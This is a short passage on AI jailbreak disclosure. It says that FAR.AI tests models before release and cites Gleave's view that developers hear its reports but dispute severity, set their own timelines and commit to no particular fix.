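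Knowing what to fix first also doesn't guarantee a fix. FAR.AI tests models for many developers before release. Gleave, who leads it, writes in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that these developers listen to its reports but dispute how serious the problems are, set their own timelines and don't promise to act on any particular finding.
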